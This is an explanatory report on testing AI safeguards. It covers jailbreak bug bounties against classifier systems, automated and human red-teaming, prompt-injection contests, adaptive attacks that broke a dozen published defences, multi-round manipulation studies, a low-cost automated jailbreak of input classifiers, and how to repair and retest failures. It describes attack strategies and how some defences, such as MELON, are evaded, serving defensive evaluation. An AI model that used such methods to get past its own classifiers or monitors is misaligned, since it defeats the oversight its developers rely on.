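Anthropic ran the bug bounty through HackerOne and received 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom already had some experience of jailbreaking. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three classifier blocks. Participants received a description of the system and tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered under the half-detail rule. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning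 which answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

Nobody recorded working hours, so Anthropic estimated them from its logs. It divided time into blocks of equal length and assumed that participants worked throughout any block in which they sent a query. With ten-minute blocks, someone who sent queries at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would count as having worked for 20 minutes. Anthropic chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the lower limit, rounded down.

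The estimate depends on survey answers, and Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their time. Scripts could also have distorted the count, but excluding queries that arrived faster than a person could send them changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, for a total of 4,720 hours. Many probably spent their first day or two trying the same obvious ideas, so working separately they may have explored less than a small team whose members built on each other's results for the same total time.

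Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 28 did not qualify, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject. None of the other 85 reports answered all ten questions, even at half detail. Real attackers can combine several jailbreaks, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant's pooled reports answered six of the ten questions at full detail.

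The questions varied greatly in difficulty, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest and only four answering the hardest. A bounty with ten questions like the easiest would have made the same safeguard look much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

They also sketch what partial success would mean for an attacker, treating the making of a weapon as a series of steps. Based on the best participant's results, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If only detailed answers were useful, an attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). But this assumes the attacker has no other source of help. Someone who got six answers from the model and the other four from a textbook or a rival's chatbot would do far better.

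The other reason for caution is that the tested system refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic learned more about usable versions of this design by testing one in its next programme.

### The comparison of four systems

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four generations of classifiers. The first was an updated version of the 2025 design, which used separate input and output classifiers.

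Further testing had shown two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces scattered through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that read the answer without the question. The second system therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. The third screened every exchange with a low-compute exchange classifier and used a stronger one to check the roughly 10% that were flagged. The fourth, intended for production, replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe, a very small detector that reads the main model's internal activity.

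As before, a high-risk attack is one that answered more than five of eight questions at half detail.

| System and the model it guarded | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
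| Two-stage exchange classifiers, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | none at full detail |
| Production version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | none |

All four systems refused less than 0.1% of real traffic, so the later ones did not do better by refusing more. The first row corrects the 2025 result, in which no one found a universal jailbreak but the system was over-strict. Against a usable version of the same design, participants found four attacks that got it to answer every question. They reported taking 27 hours each on average.

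Anthropic's main measure is the discovery rate, in the fourth column, because the systems received different amounts of attack. By this measure, the production version is almost four times as strong as the first system. But one success is very little evidence, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the two systems were equally strong, so that every query had the same chance of producing a high-risk attack. The production version received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 22%, so each of the 14 attacks would have had a 22% chance of being found there. The probability that at most one of the 14 would be is

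0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the production version about one time in seven. If the red team had continued to about 294,000 queries without a second success, that probability would have fallen to 0.05.

The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is better. All three later systems use them, and together they had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. This is still modest evidence, especially since the calculation groups the systems after the results were known. It also assumes the attacks were independent, but one participant may have found several of them.

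### What the counts leave out

A rate per query depends on what counts as a query. A script can send thousands of hopeless attempts, which lowers the rate without making the safeguard any stronger. The production version received its 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent some of them.

To exclude people who were only using the free access, Anthropic counted only queries from participants whose refusal rate exceeded 5%. This is sensible, but it makes the query count depend on the safeguard. If a classifier rarely flags anything, fewer participants exceed 5%, the query count shrinks, and the discovery rate rises. The count could also miss a careful attacker who seldom triggered the classifier.

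Time to discovery avoids some of these problems, but a system's minimum time tends to be shorter when there are more discoveries to choose from. The person who broke the production version reported spending 30 hours on it, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. If discovery times were spread evenly between 10 and 60 hours for every system, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take about 14 hours on average, and a single discovery would average 35.

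The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by participants who failed. Across the whole programme, participants worked 1,736 hours to produce that one attack. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a developer worried about one skilled and lucky attacker, while the 1,736-hour figure describes the average participant. The longer figure is also very uncertain because it rests on a single discovery. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 310 to nearly 70,000 hours per discovery.

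The third measure is coverage, the number of target questions that one attack answers. It is the measure closest to the harm Anthropic worries about, since building a weapon takes many steps. Coverage depends on the number of questions as well as their difficulty. An attack that works on 60% of questions has about an 8% chance of answering all of five questions but only a 1.7% chance of answering all of eight, so a short list lets more mediocre attacks pass as universal.

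### The attackers changed along with the safeguards

Even with many more discoveries, the four rows would not be directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the programme between the second system and the third. It raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and gave participants free access instead of credits. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking rubrics, for practice.

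Better pay and practice material should have made the later attackers stronger. If so, the later systems are better than their rates suggest. Other changes may have lowered the rates without any improvement in the systems. Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone with an attack that answered six out of eight had less reason to refine and submit it, although it would have counted as high-risk. Free access may have encouraged more casual queries. Nobody knows whether the four new questions were harder than the old ones, and the 2025 programme showed how much difficulty could matter.

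The guarded model also changed, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison much, because in earlier tests the classifiers determined most of the system's robustness.

The skill of the participants is the largest uncertainty. Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that gave full detail. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks against the same system, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. A bounty result therefore shows only how a safeguard holds up against the people who took part. The paper reports no similar expert attempt on the production version, so that version's clean result rests on the bounty alone. Government testers and FAR.AI attacked "various versions" of the system, but the paper doesn't identify which.

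Developers tend to hire the same specialists repeatedly. OpenAI, for example, used four private organisations on GPT-5.6, and their long experience with its safeguards lets them start well ahead of a newcomer. But after several rounds, developers have already used much of what the specialists know to repair the safeguards, and the specialists may overlook an approach that an outsider would try first.

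### Automated search

Programs can search for attacks for longer than people can, but they need a score to select which attempts to build on. The three methods that OpenAI used on GPT-5.6 get this guidance in different ways. Optimisation-based search changes an attack in small steps and keeps the changes that help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding successful attacks. Test-time search has an attacker try many candidates against the target and develop the best ones.

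OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could still solve 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate for this attack fell to 0%.

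That 0% applies to one repaired jailbreak. GPU hours measure how much compute the developer used, but OpenAI does not say how many universal jailbreaks the search found or how quickly they appeared, so there is no discovery rate to compare with a later model's.

Even after the enormous search, human testers at AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its abilities. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

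Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' decisions as they worked. An outsider would therefore probably take longer to succeed, but the testers' speed is still strong evidence that the machine search had missed many vulnerabilities.

Three weeks after GPT-5.6's launch, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". This result and AISI's can both be true. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and had only an ordinary customer's view of the system, while AISI could invent attacks and see inside the safeguards. Before FAR.AI published, OpenAI had also worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. A reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily have concluded that universal jailbreaks for this model were extremely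 rare.

FAR.AI's results also suggest that automated search works much better with some human guidance. The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were also far more likely to work in three or more domains. Testing with purely random search may therefore greatly overestimate what it would cost someone who knows the field to break a model.

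OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU hours for one measured portion of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra. That total excludes the computing power used by the attacker models, and OpenAI's newer attackers make better use of each hour, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than before.

OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks on Astra, but the four private organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get answers that OpenAI's policies should block, and OpenAI then weighed how well the model kept its abilities. OpenAI doesn't state whether its own jailbreaks would have met these criteria, so the results don't necessarily show that automated search works better than human testers. Using both seems safest, especially as many of the private testers already use automated tools.

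### Bounties and contests in 2026

Public programmes can attract people whom developers would not have thought to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the company's original public platform, the Arena, was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the rules of such programmes limit what their results can show.

Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It covered only indirect prompt injection, so it provides no evidence about jailbreaks. The public Arena offers only guarded versions of models, so contestants' results alone can't show how much the safeguards contributed. Gray Swan sometimes uses unguarded models in private contests, where participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The October contest's rules require a person to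 operate each agent under test, so the results can't show much about agents that run unattended.

The contestants are changing as well. In the first Arena competition, in September 2024, skilled red teamers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacking an agent now requires much more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A drop in successful attacks could therefore mean that the models are stronger, that the contestants are less capable, or both.

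OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 had tighter terms. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop application, not on the web or through the API. Asking for a single prompt leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. Paying the full reward only to the first winner gives others less reason to continue once someone has succeeded, though there were smaller awards for partial results.

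OpenAI's general Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. The public programme covers text that hijacks an agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker who planted it on 22 web pages would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The programme also excludes issues that are widely known or easy to find, which helps keep the reports novel but makes the number of accepted reports a poor guide to how many weaknesses there are.

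Money also influences which weaknesses people look for. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, almost seven times the top prize for the biology jailbreak. A skilled researcher with a free month might reasonably ignore the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another narrow offer, of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. That programme began with researchers from an earlier one, who brought experience but few new perspectives.

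People outside any testing programme keep searching for attacks after release, without having agreed with the developer on what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, while Anthropic maintained that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A developer can settle such disputes more convincingly if it has already published its definition of a successful jailbreak.

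Contest attacks also lose their novelty quickly. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* explains that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train both Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to companies. A company that buys Cygnal and tests it with old Arena attacks may therefore be testing the filter on its own training data. To run a novel-attack test, the company should ask Gray Swan which contests the filter was trained on and use only attacks collected after them.

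## Adaptation testing: can an attacker learn to get past the safeguard?

In an adaptation test, the attacker learns from the safeguard's replies, whether or not the attacks are new. For example, an attacker might take a technique the developers trained against and adjust it after every refusal. Sending 1,000 original attacks without reading the replies doesn't count as adaptation. Participants in Anthropic's bounties both invented attacks and read the replies, so a success there doesn't show how much the replies helped.

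### Setting up the test

The test runs in rounds of one attempt each. The testers have to fix several settings in advance, because each can change the result greatly.

Testers choose what feedback the attacker gets. At the least, the attacker learns whether the safeguard blocked the message. A chat user also sees the wording of the refusal, and an attacker program may get the model's reasoning, its tool calls or a grader's score. The feedback should match what the product gives its users, unless the testers are deliberately cautious. Attackers may also know nothing about the defence, have the developer's public description of it, or have the full text of its rules.

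The testers also have to decide whether the attacker and the safeguard can each use information from earlier attempts. Usually the attacker has a full record of them, while the safeguard treats each attempt as a new conversation. This is realistic for a chatbot whose users can open a new chat at any time, but not for a service that assesses accounts on their whole history.

Finally, testers should set the attacker's budget in rounds, queries, hours or dollars, and specify whether an attacker who gets stuck may start again from scratch. A program that has used 200 queries to refine a bad idea may do better by trying a new idea than by using 200 more queries to refine the old one.

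### The effort curve

A baseline test produces a rate. An adaptation test produces a curve, which shows the share of attackers who have succeeded by each level of effort. To draw it, the testers take each round i and divide the number of first successes by the number of attackers still trying. Call the result h_i. The share who have succeeded by round k is then

F(k) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_k)

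Attackers who give up drop out of the later rounds instead of counting as failures. This assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed, which probably overestimates them, so the curve may be slightly too high. h_i rises over the rounds when attackers learn. If it is the same in every round, the formula reduces to the one for repeated attempts in a baseline test.

In an invented example, an exam board's revision assistant must not reveal next month's questions. The board is choosing between two safeguards, each of which lets through 1% of a static attack set. Safeguard A compares the assistant's reply with the exam paper and, when it blocks a reply, tells the user how closely the two matched. Safeguard B gives the same one-line refusal every time. The board has 100 testers attack each safeguard for 20 rounds, and none drop out.

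| Rounds | Succeeded against A | Succeeded against B | Expected from repetition alone, at 1% a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 5% | 10% |
| 15 | 46% | 6% | 14% |
| 20 | 70% | 6% | 18% |

The testers attacking A use the match score as a guide and reword their requests until it falls below the limit. Over the last five rounds, 24 of the 54 testers still trying succeed, or about 11% per round, compared with 1% in the first round. The testers attacking B succeed less often than repetition alone would predict, because they have no feedback to guide them and mostly try variations of ideas that have already failed. If the board had stopped the test after five rounds, it would have seen no difference between A and B.

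Real curves can level off too. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports prompt-injection results by number of attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Ten independent attempts at the 17.8% rate would have succeeded at least once 86% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

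The curve also shows that, at 200 attempts, the safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A buyer who saw only a single-attempt rate could not have known this.

### The lesson from image classifiers

The rule that defenders should assume the attacker knows the design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Machine-learning researchers had to relearn it with image classifiers. Attackers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers published many defences, and between 2018 and 2020 other researchers repeatedly broke them, often with variants of simple, known attacks.

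Many of those defences had looked strong because they disrupted the attack program rather than protecting the classifier. The usual attack calculates which small change to the picture would most increase the classifier's error. Some defences made that calculation noisy or useless, so the attack failed. Harmful changes still existed, however, and an attacker who accounted for the defence could find them.

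Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers have forgotten this lesson. They write that most developers of defences either reuse a fixed collection of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program with little computation and without adjusting it to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Programs that used little computation were far better than people at attacking image models, but skilled people have usually beaten programs at attacking language models.

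### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested this argument on 12 published defences. They chose whichever of four kinds of attacker seemed most likely to succeed against each one:

- a program that uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text
- a language model that they trained by rewarding it for successful attacks, with five tries per session
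- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and a second model scores the results, for up to 800 queries
- people, more than 500 of whom joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes

The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

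| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or rearranged instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
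| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; with Data Sentinel, the attacker's task worked about as well as with no defence |

MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, shows the gap between static and adaptive tests most clearly. Its developers reported that the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a static attack and 96% with their adaptive search. They attribute this to an old problem from image research, where training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist only those attacks. The only training of this kind that gave image classifiers meaningful protection generated new attacks against the classifier throughout training.

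Knowing the design of the MELON defence raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text. An attack gets through if it makes the agent act differently in the two runs. The search program found such attacks quickly when it had the design, but only by chance without it.

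The full results also contain a warning about baseline tests. These are some of the search results on AgentDojo:

| Model and defence | Static attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 72% |
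| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but a search of at most 800 queries beat the model in three quarters of cases. A baseline test using only the static attack would have wrongly suggested that the model needed no safeguard. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON and PIGuard both scored perfectly against the static attack, but their scores differed by 18 points against the search.

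PIGuard held up best of the four filters, and did better still on the other models, where the search succeeded 49% to 64% of the time. But it cut by almost half the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its developers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They still think filters are worth having because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

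The attacks also took few queries. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit.

#### People against the search program

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program was about as good as a strong individual, and a crowd was better than both. People broke every scenario they were given, including the 29 that the program also attempted. The program broke 69% of those 29, but it had one run with no restarts, while up to 500 people attempted each scenario. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the program beat the other two.

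As in Anthropic's bounties, the share of messages that succeed is a poor measure of the defence. With MELON guarding one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants still found 69 successful attacks across the models MELON guarded. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned elsewhere.

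#### How far the result reaches

These results do not rule out every defence. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, because injected text would be bound to fail against them in most of the test scenarios. Those designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes that the team tested one at a time, whereas companies combine several layers. In the attacks on filters, the search program received the filter's confidence score, which a deployed product would normally hide. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the developers had tested their defences than of what would happen to a commercial product.

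### When developers attack their own defences

Earlier work on agents had found similar results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small agents. Without a defence, plain prompt injections succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. The defences generally lowered these rates, in the best case from 56% to 12%. The researchers then built an attack for each defence, and every attack succeeded more than half the time.

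One of the defences, a detector, flagged 61% of the plain injections. After the researchers optimised the attacks to fool both the detector and the agent, the detector flagged 1% of them on one agent and 10% on the other. In most cases, the attacks worked best against the defence they were built for. This supports testing each defence with an attack built for it instead of using one general-purpose attack for all.

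The final rates were higher than those on the undefended agents, but this doesn't mean the defences made matters worse, because the undefended agents faced only plain injections while the defended ones faced optimised attacks. The study has other limits. The attackers had full access to the models and defences, both models were weak even for 2025, and the researchers neither combined defences nor measured how often they blocked harmless material.

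An adapted attack can also do worse than one that ignores the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried three attack programs against eight defences around Gemini 2.0. The attack adapted to the defence did worse than one developed on the undefended model in eight of the 24 pairings, and as well or better in the other 16. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences in those eight pairings gave the attack program confusing signals without being any harder to beat, a problem familiar from image research. Testing with only the adaptive attacks would have overrated those defences, so it is worth running both kinds and keeping the higher success rate for each defence.

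Developers may also adapt an attack too little. JBShield is a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. Its designers tried an attack aimed at the detector and reported that it never succeeded on Meta's Llama 3. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own attack on the same detector, which succeeded up to 53.4% of the time and averaged 46.2% over five settings. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't help.

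Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks the model's activity at several points instead of one. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This looks like a real improvement, and every such test should report the increase in computing. But they were attacking their own design, as JBShield's designers had been, and an outsider could well do better. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, then release it in a form others can easily attack.

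### What happens over fifteen rounds

The studies so far mostly report the attacker's final result. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) records the whole sequence of attempts. Its benchmark has 21 simulated tasks in which one language model tries to manipulate another. In one, the defending model summarizes reviews for a conference, and the attacker, posing as a rejected paper's author, tries to get the paper accepted. The attacker remembers all its earlier attempts and the replies, and learns what the automatic check found, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

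Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing fought five battles per task, for a total of 945. A battle ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each round, for each defending model.

| Rounds | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
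| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that scored only the first round would have found no meaningful difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 and almost nothing wrong with Gemini. Even after 15 rounds, the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 rounds to save computing, when the attackers' success rate was still rising, so 11.4% is a minimum for what these attackers could achieve.

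We can't tell from the table whether attackers learn or just get more tries. If every round had the first round's 0.3% chance of success, 15 rounds would give about 4.7%, well short of 11.4%. But the 0.3% rests on only three successes, and the true rate could be three times as high. Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three of the tasks. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the attacker had talked a code reviewer into approving code that it had already repaired, but the difference is still clear with those two excluded.

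Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that started afresh each round and 17 of 54 against one that remembered the conversation. Nearly all the improvement came from a single task, extracting action items from meeting notes, where the attackers' wins fell from 13 of 18 to one. On the conference task they won five of 18 either way. Memory therefore helps a safeguard notice some kinds of persistence much more than others, so a developer has to test it on the tasks that matter.

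Results depended heavily on the attacker. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 only 17, so a developer who used only GPT-5.4 would have drawn a curve about a third as high as one who used only Opus. Some of that gap may come from attackers refusing to attack, which Jain and colleagues list as a limit on what their method can find. Using several attackers is safer. Together the three found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, although they fought three times as many battles.

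As in baseline testing, averages over tasks can hide serious weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's password in 30 of 60 battles, and Gemini in three. On the conference task, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and never beat Opus. A company choosing a model for one of these tasks should look at the curve for that task.

A successful attack may also be hard to repeat. Jain and colleagues resent the exact inputs from 62 successful battles three times to each model. The attacks worked 67% of the time on the original model and 12% of the time on the other two. Testers should replay each successful attack and report how often it works again, since an attack that works once may be of little use to someone who needs it to work reliably.

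### Is a patient attacker realistic?

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier for about $210.

Developers can reasonably object that the prices leave out most of what the attack cost. UK AISI acknowledges that it spent months on research and development, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the Institute's help. The attack sent 660,000 queries to one system and 800,000 to the other. OpenAI would probably have soon banned an ordinary account that triggered so many warnings, but it had exempted the Institute's accounts from bans. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time and fewer queries. On this view, a test with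 an unlimited attacker measures protection against someone the safeguard was never meant to stop. Strengthening the safeguard against that person could cause more false refusals for everyone else.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every successful attack as a failed safeguard, but the test is still worth running because it can measure how much effort and money an attacker needs. If a developer publishes the whole curve of attack success over successive rounds, a reader who worries about casual attackers can look at the first ten rounds, and one who worries about organised crime can look at the last. The objection is also much weaker for attacks that need little patience or money. Most of Nasr and colleagues' successful searches took fewer than about 100 queries, and Shi and colleagues found that less than $10 was enough to build a highly successful prompt injection against an undefended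 Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Skill is harder to plot on a curve, because people who copy a jailbreak need much less of it than the person who found it. Testers should therefore report separately what it takes to develop an attack and what it takes to use it afterwards. UK AISI withheld some details of its method and all of its attack texts, which keeps the attack hard for others to use for now.

Account bans deserve a test of their own, as in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. Without one, a developer can say that bans would have stopped the attack, and a critic can say that the attacker would have opened more accounts, and neither has a number. The developer could settle it by running the red team under ordinary enforcement, as follows:

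1. Give the attackers normal accounts and let the system ban them.
2. Let them open replacements, within whatever money and identity documents the threat model allows.
3. Record how many queries each account lasts, what a replacement costs, and whether the monitoring notices that the accounts belong together.
4. Plot success against the total cost, including accounts.
5. Apply the same ban rule to ordinary traffic and count the innocent customers it would remove.

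As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the system bans an account after 20 flagged messages and flags half of an attacker's messages. Each account would last about 40 queries, so 660,000 queries would take 16,500 accounts. At $2 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries, and opening that many would be conspicuous. But an attack that took only 4,000 queries would require 100 accounts, costing $200. How much the ban rule helps therefore depends partly on how many queries the attack takes.

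UK AISI's main recommendation, to monitor traffic in batches, follows the same reasoning. A search program's messages may look harmless one at a time but suspicious when thousands of slight variations are viewed together. Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack. UK AISI expects that improving the classifiers alone would do little, because the method is a general way of finding weaknesses.

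Bans and batch monitoring can do little about attackers who practise somewhere else. Some filters are free to download, so an attacker can study them privately and finish an attack before using it. Other attackers can practise on a different model. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. Prompt injection is the extreme case, because attackers can rehearse on their own copy of an agent and then send the victim one email. For attacks that can be rehearsed elsewhere, the developer should not adjust the curve for the expected effect of bans.

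## Repairing a failure and testing again

When an attack succeeds in one of the four tests, or an outsider reports one, the developer has to repair the safeguard and show that the repair works. Stopping that exact attack is usually easy, because the developer has its text. It is much harder to show that an attacker can't get the same result by changing a few words.

### The repair cycle

1. Reproduce the attack on the version of the system that failed, and measure how often it works.
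2. Grade its severity.
3. Find out which layers let it through.
4. Repair the safeguard, starting with a temporary block if the attack is severe.
5. Run the original attack again.
6. Have someone who did not write the repair try variants.
7. Send harmless requests through the repaired system and count the refusals.
8. Add the attack and its variants to the regression suite.

An attack that worked once may work nearly every time or one time in a thousand. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that a report of a harmful output state how often it appears, along with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. The team needs this frequency to decide how many times to retry the attack after a repair. If the attack worked half the time, five failed retries in a row are good evidence that the repair worked,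 since an unrepaired system would produce them only 3% of the time. If it worked one time in ten, an unrepaired system would produce five failed retries in a row 59% of the time, and the team needs 29 to bring that chance below the usual 5% limit.

The third step depends on records from inside the system. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model called the safety reasoner judges the content and blocks high-risk answers. A harmful answer that reached the user may have got past the fast classifier, in which case the safety reasoner never saw it and retraining the reasoner would not fix the failure. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI found that the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. A repair team would also need to know which stage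 missed the rest, which those totals don't show.

If the main model wrote the harmful answer, it failed along with the classifier. Retraining a classifier is generally quicker than retraining the model, so developers have good reason to start with the classifier, but it is then the system's only defense against that attack. The regression suite should record this dependence, because anyone who later loosens the classifier's threshold could let the attack through again.

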